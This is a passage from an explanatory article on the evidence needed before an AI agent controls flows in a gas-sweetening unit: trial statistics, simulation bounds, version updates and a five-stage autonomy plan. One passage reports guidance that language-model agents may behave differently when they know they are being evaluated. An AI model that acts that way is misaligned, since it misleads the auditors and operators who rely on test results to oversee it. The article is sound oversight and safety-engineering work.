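The agent at Yokkaichi may be far safer than 31 failures a year. The trial was simply too short to show it.

A good agent can also fail this kind of test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 hours, it has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 30,000 hours. After one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 / *n*, so the plant needs about 47,000 hours, or 5.4 years, to support the same claim of 1 in 10,000.

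Short trials are more likely to expose agents that fail often than agents that fail rarely. A trial of 2,000 hours has about a 90 percent chance of exposing an agent that fails ten times a year, but only about a 2 percent chance of exposing one that fails once in ten years.

The formula also assumes that the hours are representative and independent, which is doubtful. A thousand hours of steady gas in January may test an agent less than one afternoon of difficult conditions. Counting difficult events can be more informative. If rich gas arrives six times a year and the agent handles all 18 events in three years, the chance that it mishandles the next one could still be as high as 15 percent.

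Before the trial starts, the plant has to decide what counts as a failure. If operator B raises the steam just in time to prevent a trip, the record may look clean because B stepped in, so it is evidence about the agent and B together. To learn about the agent alone, the plant should count every such rescue as a failure. It should also exclude hours when the fallback controller was running the unit.

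A supplier might accumulate operating hours faster by pooling records from several plants. Ten plants would provide thirty years of operation in three years. But the plants must run the same agent under similar conditions, so a supplier that trains a separate control agent for each plant cannot pool their records.

### What simulation adds

A simulator can produce thousands of rich-gas events in a few days, including combinations too dangerous to try on a real column. CISA recommends more realistic tests, such as connecting real control hardware to a simulated process. IMDA advises running each test several times with small changes, because an agent's behaviour can vary and a rare response may be the dangerous one.

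The results apply to the simulated plant, and the real one may differ. A real failure can happen in an event that the simulator also shows as a failure, or in one that the simulator wrongly shows as safe. The real failure probability is therefore no higher than the sum

*s* + *d*

where *s* is the probability of failure in the simulator and *d* is the probability that the simulator shows a safe outcome when the plant would fail.

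Suppose the agent handles 3,000 simulated rich-gas events without a failure. The upper bound on *s* is then 0.1 percent. Engineers also replay 30 real events, and the simulator predicts the right outcome every time, so the upper bound on *d* is about 10 percent. The two bounds add up to about 10 percent. Because *d* accounts for nearly all of that total, more comparisons with the real plant would change it far more than another 100,000 simulations, especially comparisons at the low flows that only the agent uses.

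Simulation is still very useful for finding faults, since one failure in a realistic simulation is enough to justify keeping an agent out of the plant. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that language-model agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. Good results in a test that an agent can recognise are therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary work, so auditors should make test cases look like real ones.

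### When an update resets the count

A record without failures is evidence only about the version of the agent that produced it. If the supplier retrains the model every quarter, each version runs for about 2,190 hours, and that many hours without a failure supports a claim of fewer than 12 failures a year. Even after a decade of operation, the plant could not make a stronger claim about the version it is running.

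Not every update needs to reset the count to zero. If a control agent always gives the same response to the same inputs, engineers can run the new version on all the recorded inputs. If it makes identical decisions, it would have had the same clean record. This works only if the developers didn't train or tune the new version on those records, because otherwise they may have taught it to reproduce them. If the decisions differ in even a few of the recorded hours, engineers cannot assume that the rest of the old record still applies, because one different cut in steam would have changed the inputs that followed.

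An agent's track record can also stop being useful when something other than the model changes. IMDA lists model updates and altered tools as triggers for a review, along with changes in the agent's surroundings, its performance or the applicable rules. It puts an increase in autonomy in the same category as a model update, which is sensible because 2,000 good hours at 1 percent below baseline are weak evidence of how the agent would perform at 5 percent below.

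Updates to the gas-sweetening agent weaken its safety case less than they would weaken a statistical argument, because the first sub-claim covers any permitted flows, whichever version sets them. The plant still has to review each update, because a new version might change the flows faster or leave the process in states from which nobody has tested a handover.

### A staged plan from reading data to acting within limits

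The May guidance recommends phased deployment, with evaluation throughout to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's scope. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice for agents in cyber defence, saying they should begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before gaining autonomy, privileges or scope. The agencies do not specify how much evidence each step needs. The plan below does so for the gas-sweetening unit, but its numbers are design judgements that no plant has tested.

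| Stage | What the agent may do | Conditions for starting | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only | Calculates flows that only engineers see | Named owner; complete logs; one-way data connection; a reason why conventional control is not enough | Three months of data; engineers can explain every large difference from the operators' choices |
| 2. Recommend | Shows proposed flows, which operators enter by hand | Trained operators; a screen that shows the age of each input | Three months; seeded errors have measured how often the crew accepts bad advice |
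| 3. Act after approval | Writes new flows once an operator accepts them | Tested limits, disabling button and fallback controller; few enough requests for the operator to read | 500 approved moves; successful handovers from the lowest flows used |
| 4. Act within narrow limits | Moves both flows by up to 1 percent under supervision | Safety case accepted for 1 percent; an auditor has tried to get past the limits | 2,000 hours without a dangerous failure or a rescue; no rise in alarms or trips |
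| 5. Act within full limits | Moves both flows by up to 5 percent under supervision | New safety case for 5 percent, with a test at the lowest flows; the crew has passed new seeded tests | None; regular review continues |

The time limits in the first four stages add up to most of a year, so plant staff can observe the agent in several seasons. The 2,000 hours in stage 4 are meant only to expose a bad agent. The argument for stage 5 rests mainly on the new safety case.

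Engineers should extend an agent's authority one change at a time. If they widen its limits and reduce supervision in the same week, and alarms then increase, they won't know which change to reverse.

In stage 2, operators enter the recommendations they like and ignore the rest, so the plant may run well even if some of the agent's advice is bad. Before stage 3, engineers should go through the stage 2 records and check what the rejected recommendations would have done, using the simulator where necessary.

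Two of IMDA's case studies show how organizations prepare before expanding agents' use or autonomy. Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. During that phase it built the central logging and tested the safeguards needed for wider use. The drug company MSD defines five levels of agent autonomy. Before enabling the higher levels, it is installing software that enforces its policies while an agent runs. Neither case involves a running industrial process, but the limits in the gas unit should likewise work before the agent receives the authority they are meant to restrict.

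Moving back a stage should be easier than moving forward. The May guidance recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. In the gas unit, the agent could return to stage 2, with the fallback controller running both flows, if an operator has to rescue the process, a limit test fails or an analyser is lost. Software can make that change immediately, but only the site manager should be able to reverse it, after an independent auditor has reviewed the cause, because the project team and the supplier both benefit from a larger role for the agent.

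By stage 5, a year of good performance may have made the operators complacent, so the crew has to pass new seeded tests before the agent's limits widen. If the crew's miss rate has risen from 15 to 40 percent, the plant should delay the extension even if the agent's record is perfect.

A maintenance agent would need different stages, because its authority grows by type of task. It could begin by summarising sensor data, then draft work orders, and later issue routine ones without approval, such as an order to grease a fan bearing. A person would handle orders to isolate equipment at every stage. The agencies advise testing agents at different levels of autonomy and with different tools, since both can change an agent's performance. A good record of drafting orders therefore doesn't show that the agent can safely issue them.

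The plan has no unsupervised stage. Removing the operator would take away a layer of protection that the safety case uses to meet its target, and the company would have to replace that layer with equipment.

A plant may also have good reason to stop before stage 5. CISA's hypothetical business case for a tool that predicts generator failures sets targets in advance, including 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs. The gas plant could set a similar target for energy. If the agent achieves nearly all the saving at 3 percent below baseline, the company gains little by letting it go to 5 percent.
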